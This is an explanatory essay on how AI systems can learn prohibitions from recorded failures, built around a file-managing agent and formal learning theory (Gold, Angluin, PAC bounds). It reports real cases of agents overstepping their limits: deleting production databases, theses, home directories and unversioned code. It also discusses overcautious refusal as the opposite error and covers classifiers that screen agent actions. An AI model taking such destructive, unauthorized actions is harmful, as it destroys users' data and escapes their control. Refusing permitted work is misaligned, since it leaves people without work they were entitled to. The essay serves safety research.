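# How much an AI system can learn about forbidden behavior from examples of failure

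## What it means to learn a prohibition from failures

Learning a prohibition from failures means working out what a system must not do from recorded cases in which some system did it. The problem arises whenever people can recognize a bad act when they see it but cannot list all bad acts in advance. Linguists, statisticians and psychologists have studied versions of this problem for decades. Developers of AI systems face it when they have a log of failures and want a system that avoids future failures of the same kind, which will look somewhat different from those in the log.

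### Five deletions and three learners

Take an AI agent (a language model that a surrounding program allows to run commands on a computer) that manages files for a user. The agent must not delete what it did not create and cannot restore. A deletion breaks the rule only if both conditions hold, so the agent may throw away a temporary file that it made itself, and it may delete one of the user's files if it can bring the file back from a backup. Suppose nobody has told the agent any of this, and the developer has only a log of five deletions that users complained about:

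1. Asked to tidy the desktop, the agent deleted the only draft of a thesis.
2. With the disk nearly full, it deleted a folder of photographs from 2019.
3. It deleted an old settings file that held the only copy of a database password.
4. It ran a clean-up command that wiped out source code the user had written two days earlier and never put under version control.
5. A script it wrote removed a database of invoices that had no backup.

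The log is invented, but agents do behave this way. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Deletions made up 39% of the cases with a confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where the outcome for the data was known. One user asked an agent to delete only the files the agent had created, but it deleted all the project's code. In April 2026, an agent erased the production database of a small company, PocketOS, and its backups in a single call to the cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

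Three learners could draw different rules from the five-entry log. The memorizing learner avoids only the five deletions listed. The generalizing learner avoids deleting anything that the agent did not create and cannot restore. The refusing learner never deletes anything. All three fit the log perfectly, since none of them would repeat any of the five deletions. Many other rules fit it too. For instance, everything deleted in the log was more than a day old, so a learner could conclude that it should never delete anything more than a day old. The mistake would not show until the user asked it to clear out last month's temporary files and it refused.

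### The forbidden set and the two ways to get it wrong

The *forbidden set*, F, is all the behaviors that a prohibition covers, including those nobody has seen yet. A *failure* is one observed case of forbidden behavior, labeled as such, and S is the set of failures in the log. A *permitted example* is a behavior labeled as acceptable. H is the set of behaviors that a learner ends up avoiding. To fit the log, H has to contain S, which sets a minimum for H but no maximum. The memorizing learner has the smallest possible H, equal to S, while the refusing learner's H covers every deletion. F lies somewhere between the two.

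A "behavior" here has to mean an action together with its situation, because the command that destroyed the thesis would have been fine if a backup existed. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of an out-of-scope action, which is one that the user's request authorizes neither explicitly nor implicitly, and that either changes something on the machine or reads from a place declared sensitive. What is authorized depends on the request, so F can't be replaced by a list of commands. The people who defined F may also be unsure what it includes. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes an agent that set out to remove duplicates it had created and also deleted a production database, which the cloud provider restored within a day. Whether that deletion belongs in F depends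 on whether "cannot restore" means that the agent cannot or that nobody can, and the five entries in the log are consistent with both readings.

A learner can make two kinds of mistakes. It can treat a forbidden behavior as permitted, which is a *missed failure*, or treat a permitted behavior as forbidden, which is a *false alarm*. A learner has *memorized* a prohibition if it avoids the failures in its training data but not forbidden behaviors it hasn't seen. It has *generalized* the prohibition if it avoids those unseen behaviors while still doing what is permitted, so a learner that refuses everything has not generalized.

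Training data cannot tell these outcomes apart, so testers use held-out cases, meaning labeled cases that they kept away from the learner. On a held-out set T:

- missed-failure rate = (forbidden cases in T that the learner treats as permitted) / (all forbidden cases in T)
- false-alarm rate = (permitted cases in T that the learner treats as forbidden) / (all permitted cases in T)

Suppose the test set T contains 40 forbidden deletions and 60 permitted ones, none of which appeared in training. The memorizing learner, which recognizes only the failures it has seen, misses all 40 forbidden deletions but raises no false alarms. The refusing learner, which rejects every deletion, catches all 40 but also rejects the 60 permitted ones. Only the generalizing learner makes neither kind of error. Most of this would be lost in a single accuracy figure. If one deletion in a thousand is forbidden, as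 might be the case in ordinary use, the memorizing learner is right 99.9% of the time even though it misses every new forbidden deletion.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a classifier that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The false-alarm rate is a fairly precise estimate because the sample is large, but about nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Examples of failure are usually scarcer than ordinary ones, for testing as well as for training. Anthropic explains that its set is small because a case enters it only when the agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone captures and labels it.

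Scores that count only avoidance overrate a system that has learned to refuse too much. OpenAI tests whether its models can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes and data. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.83 out of 1 for avoidance alone and 0.44 for both avoiding the damage and completing the task correctly. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second. A model can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to caution, so the gap between the two scores is not a false-alarm rate. An instruction that prevents unwanted actions can also prevent necessary ones. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues gave coding agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The agents should have changed nothing, but they often edited the code anyway. Telling them to reproduce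 the bug first partly solved this problem, but when a bug was only half fixed, the same instruction led agents to leave alone code that still needed a patch.

Held-out cases also have to be new in the right respects. Zhong and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks the standard delete command `rm` does not stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`, which also delete files. A learner that had memorized "no `rm` on documents" would pass a held-out test made up of `rm` commands on other documents.

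The wording of a test can spoil it too. In one scenario that Qu and colleagues built, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder containing two junk files, two project files, and an old settings file with the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agent products tested destroyed the credentials. The researchers also wrote two versions of each scenario's prompt, identical except that one included a statement of what the user consented to. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of cases with that statement and 17.1% without it. A developer who wants to know whether an agent has learned a boundary must leave it out of the prompt, because including it tests whether the agent can read the boundary.

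A failure rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of destructive actions in simulated workplaces of 0.0% for Astra and 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, when neither model had been shown a policy on asking for confirmation. OpenAI built several of its other alignment tests for Astra after training ended, so Astra could not have memorized the cases, but the company still warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If a tester sees no failures in n forbidden cases, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, and this bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way.

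### Why "positive" and "negative" mislead

Each logged deletion is both a negative example of permitted behavior and a positive example of forbidden behavior. Research traditions differ in which description they use.

In the formal study of language learning that E. Mark Gold began in 1967, a positive example is a member of the set the learner is trying to identify, and a negative example is a non-member. Linguists take that set to be the language itself, so *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* defines "negative evidence" as examples of sentences that are not in the language. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes children as surrounded by a stream of valid sentences with few negative examples. Statisticians who work on PU learning, surveyed in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), call known members of the class they are looking for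 positive, even when that class is unwelcome. Anthropic uses the word the same way when it calls a blocked harmless action a false positive.

| Tradition | "Positive" means | A logged deletion is |
|---|---|---|
| Formal language learning | a member of the target set | positive if the target is the forbidden set, negative if it is permitted behavior |
| Language acquisition | a sentence of the language | negative, by analogy with an ungrammatical sentence |
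| PU learning | a known member of the class sought | positive |
| Classifiers that screen agents' actions | an action flagged as dangerous | positive |
| Reinforcement learning | a reward for the behavior | negative |

Treating failures as negative examples can lead to wrong conclusions about what can be learned from them. Gold proved that some families of languages can be learned from positive and negative examples together but not from positive examples alone, a result that *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) restates. This result helps a developer with a log of failures only if the developer also has examples of permitted behavior. When the target is the forbidden set, failures are positive examples, so a log of failures alone leaves the developer in the less informative of Gold's two settings. Learning theorists call this positive-only learning, but the plainer name *failures-only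 learning* avoids the confusion.

### What can accompany the failures

The five-entry log contains only failures, as collections of incidents tend to. Zhong and colleagues left out every report in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. That was sensible for a study of misuse, but it removed the cases that would show a learner when deletion is allowed.

*Failures with permitted examples* give H the upper bound it lacked. If the log also records that the agent deleted its own temporary files and that the user was content, the refusing learner no longer fits. The learner that spares everything more than a day old doesn't fit either if one of those temporary files was a month old. The memorizing learner still fits, however many permitted examples are added, because none of them is on its list of five. More failures won't rule it out either, since it can add them to the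 list. Ruling it out requires limiting which rules the learner may consider or favoring some rules over others.

*Failures with unlabeled records* are what a company usually has when its agents have made thousands of deletions that nobody reviewed. Most of those deletions were presumably fine, but treating them all as permitted examples would be a mistake because some failures go unnoticed. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user found out, 10% of users noticed only later and 8% of those affected never did. PU learning has methods for this mixture.

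*Failures paired with corrections* show what the agent did and what it should have done in the same situation. For the tidied desktop, the correction might be to delete the installer files and ask about the thesis. Because most of the situation stays constant, a pair narrows down what made the difference, especially if the failure is a *near miss*, which closely resembles permitted behavior but differs in the respect that matters. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a real near miss. GPT-5.6 tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, in order to set up a temporary directory, and then mistakenly deleted the home directory itself. Deleting the temporary directory would have been harmless. A learner could still draw a narrow lesson from this pair (not to change that variable) or a broad one (to check what a path points to before deleting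 it).

### Where a language model meets failures during training

Developers first *pretrain* a language model on a very large body of text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, training minimizes a loss, the sum of −log p(token | preceding text), and it treats every passage the same way. If an angry user posts the command that erased a home directory, training makes both the command and the angry words more probable in that context. The model can learn a great deal about failures this way, including that people deplore them, but nothing in the loss marks the command as something to avoid. Developers also filter the text, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.6, but filtering removes bad passages rather than labeling them as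 failures.

The next method is *fine-tuning on demonstrations*. The developer collects examples of good responses and trains the model to predict them, with the same loss as before. For the file agent, these might be transcripts of permitted behavior, in which an agent lists a folder, deletes its own temporary files and asks about the rest. Adding the five failures to the demonstrations would teach the model to imitate them. The developer can instead rewrite each failure as its correction and train on that, but then the wrong action never appears in the training data. Or the developer can change the loss so that it lowers the probability of selected outputs, as in unlikelihood training.

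*Training on preferences* identifies failures as the worse responses. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A logged deletion can serve as the rejected response and its correction as the preferred one.

*Training on rewards*, or reinforcement learning, works without a log. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. The failures are the model's own, and it produces new ones as long as it keeps misbehaving. OpenAI has used this method on a prohibition very close to the one in the running example. Its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while they were working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex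 System Card* (2026) says that the company therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The previous version had the same training, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that it scored 0.76 for avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex three models earlier. A model that changed nothing would also earn the reward for not reverting edits, so that reward can teach the intended prohibition only if the model is also rewarded for getting the work done.

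## What unlimited examples can settle

Five examples of failure fit many possible rules, and the obvious remedy is to collect more examples. Some of the oldest theorems about learning cover the case where the examples never run out. They help distinguish a learner that gets a prohibition wrong because it has seen too few examples from one that would get it wrong however many it saw. A longer log would fix the first problem, but the second requires a different kind of information or a learner restricted to fewer possible rules from the start.

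### Text and informant

In Gold's 1967 model, a learner tries to identify a target set from an endless sequence of examples. It starts with a family of candidate sets that it knows includes the target, and after each example it names one candidate. It *identifies the target in the limit* if, after finitely many examples, it names the target and never changes its answer again. It identifies the family if it does this for every set in the family, whatever order the examples come in. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess is right, and it doesn't have to know when it has succeeded.

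Gold compared two ways of presenting examples, which his abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, calls text and informant. A *text* contains only members of the target, in any order, and includes every member at least once. An *informant* lists every possible case, each labeled as a member or a non-member. If the target is the forbidden set, a text is an endless log of failures in which every forbidden behavior eventually appears, and an informant is an endless log of all behaviors, each labeled forbidden or permitted. No developer will ever have either log, but a text is the most that a learner could get from failures alone. So if no learner can reliably learn a rule from a text, a real log of failures won't be enough either.

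The family of all finite sets is easy to learn. The learner's answer is always the set of cases it has seen so far. Once it has seen every member of a finite target, that answer is correct and stops changing, though *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* notes that the learner cannot signal that it has finished. This is the memorizing learner from the file example. If the forbidden set is a finite list, there is nothing to learn beyond its members.

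### Gold's theorem

Gold proved that no learner can identify, from text, a family that contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021) gives a short modern statement of this result. For any learner that identifies every finite set correctly, the proof builds a text of the infinite set on which that learner never settles. The rule against deleting what the agent did not create and cannot restore is an infinite set, because it covers endlessly many files and situations.

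Call the infinite set F and list its members as f1, f2, f3 and so on.

1. Show the learner f1 over and over. If this went on forever it would be a text for the set {f1}. The learner gets every finite set right, so at some point it has to name {f1}. Stop there.
2. Show f2 over and over. The whole sequence, continued forever, would now be a text for {f1, f2}, so at some point the learner has to name {f1, f2}. Stop there.
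3. Do the same with f3, f4 and the rest. Each time, wait until the learner names the finite list of what it has seen, and then bring in the next member.

Every member of F eventually appears, so the full sequence is a text for F. But the learner answers with a finite list infinitely many times, and each of those answers is wrong.

A learner that could learn any list of banned actions will, on some endless log of failures, keep returning to the conclusion that only the actions logged so far are banned. It adds each new failure to its list but still misses those that haven't happened yet, however long the log gets.

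This doesn't make the infinite rule unlearnable. A learner that always answers F, whatever it sees, learns F from no examples at all. What no learner can do is learn F and also remain able to learn every list. To generalize from failures alone, it has to write off some lists in advance, for instance by assuming that nobody would want to forbid exactly those five deletions and nothing else. People make that assumption without noticing. (How much of it children bring to grammar is an old dispute in which, as Johnson (2004) describes, cognitive scientists have leaned heavily on Gold's theorem.)

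The trouble remains when the examples are drawn at random instead of presented in a contrived order. *On the Limits of Language Generation* shows that if no learner can identify a family from text, then for every learner there is some target in the family, and some way of drawing the examples, for which the learner's chance of error does not shrink to zero.

### Why an informant is enough

With an informant, a simple procedure identifies the target in any countable family, meaning one whose members can be written as a list L1, L2, L3 and so on, even an infinite list. The learner must be able to check whether a given case belongs to a given candidate. After each example, it names the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far. Suppose the target first appears as the 40th candidate. Each of the 39 before it differs from the target in at least one case. For each one, the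 informant eventually presents such a case, and the label rules that candidate out for good. No label ever contradicts the target, so the learner reaches the 40th candidate after finitely many examples and stays there.

The family still contains the bare lists that caused the problem. But each list now has a fixed place in the order, and only finitely many come before the infinite rule, so the learner runs out of lists to choose instead.

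The same procedure can get stuck on a text. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains that if an earlier candidate contains the whole target and more, no member of the target will ever contradict it. "Never delete anything" is such a candidate. It covers every deletion that could appear in a log of failures, so if it comes before the target on the list, the learner stops there and becomes the refusing learner.

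Putting the narrow rules first doesn't fix this. The infinite rule has to appear somewhere on the list, say in 1,000th place, so only 999 candidates can come before it. Infinitely many finite sets of its members must therefore come later. If one of those is the target, the learner never reaches it, because every example also fits the infinite rule.

### Angluin's condition

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify a family from text if and only if every set L in the family has a *telltale*. A telltale is a finite set T of members of L such that no set in the family both contains T and is a proper subset of L (lies inside L without being all of it). Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that a narrower set in the family was the right one. A learner that is a computer program also needs a way to find the telltales.

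One family that meets this condition is the set of rules that each forbid one folder, including everything in its subfolders. The learner only has to work out which folder is forbidden. Any file directly in that folder is a telltale, because a folder rule that covers the file must cover the whole folder. The learner guesses the smallest folder that contains all the failures so far, so one failure involving a file directly in the forbidden folder is enough to protect everything in it, no matter how many files there are.

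Gold's family fails the condition. Any finite subset T of the infinite set F is itself one of the candidates, and it contains T and is smaller than F, so no finite set can serve as a telltale for F.

Whether F has a telltale depends on what else is in the family. Without the finite lists, F may well have one. The number of failures needed to teach this prohibition therefore depends on which other prohibitions the learner would consider.

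### Checking a system instead of naming the rule

A developer might ask only whether a given system ever breaks the rule, without trying to learn the whole rule. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study that question for hallucinations, the plausible but false statements language models produce. In their setup, K is the set of all correct statements, drawn from a countable family of candidates, and G is the set of statements the language model can output. A detector reads a text of K and can check whether any given statement is in G. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether G contains anything outside K.

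This is just as hard as naming K, though it looks much easier. A detector exists for a family if and only if a learner could identify that family from text. If a learner can identify K, the detector can compare G with the learner's current guess, statement by statement. Conversely, someone with a working detector can identify K by giving the detector each candidate on the list as if it were a language model's output. The detector eventually flags every candidate that contains something outside K, and the examples eventually rule out every candidate that leaves out part of K, so the first candidate to survive both checks is K.

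(An example in the paper is mistaken. It gives the family whose members are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on as one for which no detector exists. But the number i is a telltale for the multiples of i, so a learner can identify this family by guessing the smallest number it has seen. The theorem itself is unaffected.)

Detection becomes possible for every countable family when the detector has an informant, which labels every statement in the domain as correct or incorrect. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement in G that is labeled incorrect. If G contains a falsehood, the informant eventually labels it.

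Karbasi and colleagues present this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback, and it does show that labeled falsehoods carry information that correct statements lack. But the detector in the proof never generalizes. It checks G against a growing list of known falsehoods, and it works only because the list eventually includes every falsehood. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a detector with a realistic number of labels could recognize an unlabeled falsehood. The paper leaves open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it works despite errors in them.

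The first theorem has a counterpart for prohibitions. Let K be the forbidden set and let G be everything that some system refuses to do, so that anything in G but outside K is a false alarm. Determining from failures alone whether a system raises any false alarms is then as hard as identifying the forbidden set. Missed failures are easier to find, because anything forbidden that the system permits will turn up in an endless log of failures. So a developer who tests only on failures will learn in time that a system is too permissive, but may never learn that it is too strict.

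### Staying within bounds without finding them

An agent may not need to know exactly where the boundary lies in order to act. Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's text but changed the task. The target K is now infinite, and after each example the learner outputs a string it has not yet seen. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to K. One algorithm does this from positive examples alone for every countable family, including families that no learner can identify.

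Their first illustration uses evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers, some of which run forever in one direction and some in both. No learner can identify this family from text, because it can never be sure whether the numbers have a lowest member. But it can easily produce new members. Once 3 and 7 have appeared, every remaining candidate must also contain 11, 15, 19 and so on. These numbers belong to the *closure* of the sample, which is the set of numbers shared by all candidates consistent with the sample, so the learner can safely output any of them.

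Sometimes the closure contains nothing new. For example, if each sequence may also include any finite collection of stray numbers, all the examples so far could be strays. To get around this, the general algorithm takes the first t candidates on the list after t examples and keeps those that contain all the examples. A surviving candidate is *critical* if it lies inside every surviving candidate earlier on the list. The algorithm outputs a new string from the last critical candidate. Each critical candidate lies inside those before it, and after some finite time K is permanently one of them. From then on, the last critical candidate is either K or a part of K, so the output is valid, even though the algorithm never determines which.

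An agent could learn to stay within the set K of permitted behaviors from permitted examples alone. It might not be very useful, though, because its learning algorithm can restrict it to smaller and smaller parts of K. A file agent, for example, could end up deleting only its own temporary files from the current day.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noted this tension between validity and *breadth*. A generator has breadth if it can eventually produce every member of K that it has not yet seen. *On the Limits of Language Generation* shows that, for any family that learners cannot identify from text, no generator in a broad class can have both validity and breadth when it learns from positive examples alone. This class includes models that write one token at a time. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of strings doesn't help, at least if its range of outputs eventually stops changing.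 If it also gets strings from outside K, labeled as such, it can have both validity and breadth for every countable family.

A permitted behavior that the agent never produces counts as a false alarm here. An agent can avoid all forbidden behavior without examples of failure, but in general it can't learn to produce every permitted behavior without them. In this setting, then, the examples add only usefulness.

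### When a valid output can be harmful

All of this assumes that the positive examples contain nothing forbidden, but real records of completed tasks mix good and bad. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) handles this mixture with two sets. K contains every valid output, such as every deletion that would free up disk space when a user asks for more. F (called H in the paper) contains everything forbidden. The two can overlap, since deleting a thesis also frees up space. The learner sees examples from K labeled valid and examples from F labeled harmful, and eventually sees every member of both sets. It should output new members of K minus F, which are valid and not harmful. If K minus F is finite or empty, it should eventually output a special symbol that means "no answer".

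The paper proves that no learner can always identify K minus F, even though harmful examples seem as if they should make this easier than Gold's problem. Its construction uses arithmetic progressions, but a simplified version can use the integers. Let K be all the integers, so that the label "valid" carries no information. The harmful set always contains 0, 2, 4 and all the larger even numbers. It may also contain no negative numbers, those from −1 down to some limit, or all of them. An adversary, the imaginary opponent who chooses the examples, shows the even numbers as harmful until the learner answers that no negative number is harmful. The adversary then reveals that −1 is harmful, waits until the learner answers that −1 is the only harmful negative number, and continues in the same way with −2 and the rest. If the learner never gives the expected answer at some stage, the adversary reveals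 no more negative numbers and the learner stays wrong forever. If the learner always gives it, every negative number turns out to be harmful and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. This is the same argument as Gold's proof, with finite lists of negative numbers.

The paper uses a reduction to compare the difficulty of generating safe outputs with that of identifying the safe set. It assumes that a safe generator exists and applies it to pairs of candidates from an identification problem. For candidates A and B, the generator receives A as the valid set and B as the harmful one. If it finds nothing to output, A must lie inside B. Repeating this for every pair sorts the candidates from narrow to broad, and the learner then picks the narrowest one that fits the examples. If this worked, safe generation would be at least as hard as identification.

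This argument has a gap, because a learner can know how the candidates are nested and still be unable to identify the target. In Gold's family, it is obvious which sets contain which, but identification still fails because new narrow candidates that fit the examples keep appearing further down the list.

The impossibility itself holds, because another argument in the paper proves it directly. In the simplest version of that argument, K is all the positive whole numbers, and F is either all of K or the even numbers together with every number from 1 to n, where n may be zero. The adversary first shows only even numbers as harmful. The generator must eventually output an odd number, because otherwise it would fail when n is zero. The adversary then shows every number up to and including that one as harmful, and waits for a larger odd number. If this goes on forever, everything in K is harmful,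 so the only correct response is "no answer", yet the generator has output a harmful number infinitely many times.

The only difficulty in this example is knowing when to give up. A generator that always outputs a new odd number, larger than any odd number shown to be harmful, would succeed for every finite n and fail only when nothing safe is left. Even full knowledge of both sets wouldn't always reveal whether anything safe is left. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide in general whether K minus F is empty. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given computer program will ever finish running, which is known to be impossible.

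Safe generation is possible if every candidate for K, minus every candidate for F, leaves infinitely many outputs. The learner keeps two guesses, one no larger than K and one no smaller than F, and outputs something in the first and outside the second. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm supplies the guess for K. For F, going down the list of candidates is good enough. On a text, that procedure can stop too early, but only at a rule that covers every failure, and an overly broad rule here causes only some false alarms.

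That condition assumes that, in practice, plenty of permitted behavior remains whichever prohibition turns out to be correct. This seems reasonable for a file agent, which can nearly always list a folder or ask the user a question. Anastasopoulos and colleagues also mention that if only finitely many valid outputs are harmful, the agent can memorize the harmful ones. They advise defining harm narrowly, because the difficulty comes mainly from a family of harmful sets broad enough to cover all of K.

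Negative examples achieve much more for Karbasi and colleagues than they do here because an informant labels every case as one thing or the other. In safe generation, harmful cases get a label that settles their status, but harmless cases only ever get the label "valid", which harmful cases can get too. In the example with negative numbers, no label ever marks −5 as harmless, so the learner's only evidence is that −5 hasn't yet appeared among the harmful numbers. The learner has a text of F, plus many labels that don't help determine which cases are harmless. A system that learns from an incident log and a large record of completed tasks is in much the same position.

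Letting the learner ask questions would close the gap only if it could ask an unlimited number. In a second paper, *Language Generation in the Limit*, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) let the learner ask whether a string of its choice belongs to the target. With unlimited questions, the learner can identify every countable family, but a finite number of questions doesn't add to the families it can generate from.

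### How many errors come first

Success in the limit allows any number of errors beforehand, which matters when one error can destroy somebody's thesis. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) count these errors in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*. Their generator repeatedly outputs a string and then sees a new example from the target. As before, it gets only positive examples, and nobody tells it when it has made an error.

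If there are N candidates, the generator can limit its total errors to log₂ N, rounded down. With 1,000 candidates, that means at most nine. The method gives each candidate a starting weight of 1 and always outputs the unseen string with the greatest combined weight among the candidates that contain it. After each new example, it discards the candidates that don't contain the example and doubles the weight of those that contain the example but not the generator's last output. The true target's weight therefore doubles after every error. This way of choosing outputs keeps the total weight from rising above N. After m errors the target's weight is 2^m, which can't exceed N, so m is at most log₂ N. No bound that depends only on N can be lower.

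For an infinite list of candidates, the bound depends on the target's position in the list. If the target is the i-th candidate, the learner makes at most about 3 log₂ i errors, so it makes no more than 60 for a target in millionth place.

These error counts are small, but the errors can come very late. Suppose two candidates share a million strings and nothing else. The generator can safely output shared strings until they run out. It then has to choose a string from one candidate, and the adversary can make sure that it chooses the wrong one. Its only error comes after a million correct outputs. For a finite family, Kleinberg and colleagues give one algorithm that achieves both the logarithmic limit on errors and the best possible guarantee on when the last one occurs. Some infinite families force a trade-off, because any algorithm that matches the best known guarantees on the time of the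 last error must make a number of errors proportional to the target's place on the list.

### Leanings, noise and sample size

The learner's prior leanings matter a great deal to the count of errors, though they hardly matter in Gold's model, where the order of the candidates affects only how long success takes. The general error bound of Kleinberg and colleagues includes the term log₂(W/w), where w is the true rule's starting weight and W is the total weight of all the candidates. Halving the true rule's starting weight raises the bound by one error. A pretrained language model has strong leanings of this kind, but none of these theorems describes them.

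Most of the theorems also assume that every example is correct. A learner that works down a list with an informant will discard the true rule at the first wrong label and never return to it. Bai and colleagues constructed families from which a learner can generate when the examples are perfect, but not when a single wrong string is added or a single string is left out. Those families are too large to list. For a countable family, generation is still possible with any finite number of wrong examples, because the learner can add to its list every version of every candidate with finitely many extra strings, and treat the flawed sequence as a perfect text of one of these versions. Once all the wrong strings have appeared, its new outputs come from the real target. This method requires unlimited examples, and it doesn't show how much damage one mislabeled failure does in a log of fifty.

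The biggest omission in Gold's model is sample size. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with only two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. A learner identifies the target by answering "even length" until a string of odd length appears, then switching to "all strings". Yet no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct answer, because the adversary can show as many even strings as it likes before the first odd one. Similarly, if every file in a log of failures happened to have no backup, the developer can't tell whether the rule protects all files or only those without backups, and no fixed length of log guarantees an answer. Shafer (2021) uses such limitations in his lecture notes, *Language Identification in the Limit*, to motivate Leslie Valiant's probably approximately correct learning, the model that displaced Gold's in the 1980s. A learner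 in Valiant's model only has to be right, with high probability, about most cases from the same source as its training cases. This weaker goal makes it possible to calculate how many examples are enough.

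## How many failures suffice when failures are all there is

Valiant's model is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Chan (2021) defines it in *Notes 7*, a set of university lecture notes. A source produces cases according to a probability distribution that the learner does not know. The learner receives m independent cases, each with its label, and outputs a rule. The developer chooses two tolerances: e, the acceptable error rate on new cases, and d, the acceptable chance that an unlucky sample leaves the learner's error rate above e. A family of rules is PAC learnable if, for every e and d, some number m is large enough to meet both tolerances for every rule in the family and every distribution. Chan points out that one m can work for every distribution because new cases come from the same distribution as the sample, so the learner will rarely meet the kinds of cases that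 its sample left out.

How large m has to be depends on the family's *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules in the family can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules that forbid deleting any file older than some cutoff has VC dimension 1. Its rules can label a single file either way, but given two files of different ages, no rule forbids deleting the newer one while permitting deletion of the older one. The family of all finite lists of banned actions has infinite VC dimension because it can label any finite set of cases in any way. *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) reviews the classic result that a family is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. With labels of both kinds, the choice of method hardly matters, because any rule in the family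 that fits a large enough sample is good enough.

### Forbidding only what every candidate forbids

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of failures-only learning in which every example comes from the forbidden part of the distribution, but the error rate counts mistakes on all cases, including permitted ones. Fitting the sample is no longer enough, because a learner that refuses everything fits every log of failures.

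The standard method, the *closure algorithm*, forbids a case exactly when every rule that fits the log forbids it. These cases form the closure of the log. If the true rule is in the family, it is one of the rules that fit the log, so the algorithm may miss failures but never raises a false alarm.

Suppose the developer of the file agent lists 20 yes-or-no conditions that might matter, such as "the agent did not create the file", "the agent cannot restore it" and "the file is more than a day old". The true rule forbids a deletion when certain of these conditions all hold, but the learner isn't given them. The closure algorithm keeps every condition that all the logged failures share. From the five deletions in the log, it would keep the two that matter, and also "more than a day old", because all five files were. The learned rule would then protect last week's thesis draft but not one written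 this morning. A sixth failure involving a newer file would remove the extra condition.

If a wrong rule would miss more than a share e of all failures, each logged failure had a chance of more than e to expose it, so the rule fits all m logged failures with probability below (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). If the family has N rules, the chance that any such rule fits the log is below N·exp(−em), which is at most d once m reaches (1/e) ln(N/d). With 20 conditions there are 2^20 possible rules, about a million, and 338 failures are enough for e = d = 0.05. Each further condition doubles the number of rules but adds only about 14 failures. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a bound of the same form for verifiers that check the reasoning of language models.

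### The rectangle

Counting rules doesn't work when the conditions involve measurements, because a cutoff can fall anywhere, which makes the family of rules infinite. Suppose the developer records two numbers for every deletion, the file's size and the days since anyone opened it. Users object when both numbers fall within certain ranges, so the forbidden region is a rectangle on a chart of size against days. The learner is given the region's shape but not the position of its edges. The closure of the log is the smallest rectangle that contains all the logged failures.

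Chan proves a bound for this algorithm. His version counts permitted examples too, though the algorithm ignores them. For failures alone, with e as the tolerated share of missed failures, the argument goes like this:

1. Inside the true rectangle, mark a strip along the top edge, just deep enough that a failure lands in it with probability e/4. Do the same along the other three edges.
2. If each strip contains at least one logged failure, the learned rectangle reaches into all four. Everything it misses then lies within the strips, so it misses at most a share e of failures.
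3. A single failure avoids a given strip with probability 1 − e/4. All m failures avoid it with probability (1 − e/4)^m, which is at most exp(−em/4).
4. The chance that at least one of the four strips is empty is therefore at most 4·exp(−em/4). This is no more than d if m is at least (4/e) ln(4/d).

For e = d = 0.05, the formula gives 80 × ln 80, or 351 failures. Increasing confidence by reducing d from 5% to 0.1% raises the number only to 664, but increasing accuracy by reducing e from 5% to 1%, while keeping d at 5%, raises it to 1,753. With 20 measurements instead of two, the forbidden region has 40 sides instead of four, and the number rises to 5,348. Even irrelevant measurements raise it, because the learner can find out that file size doesn't matter only by seeing failures with files of nearly every size.

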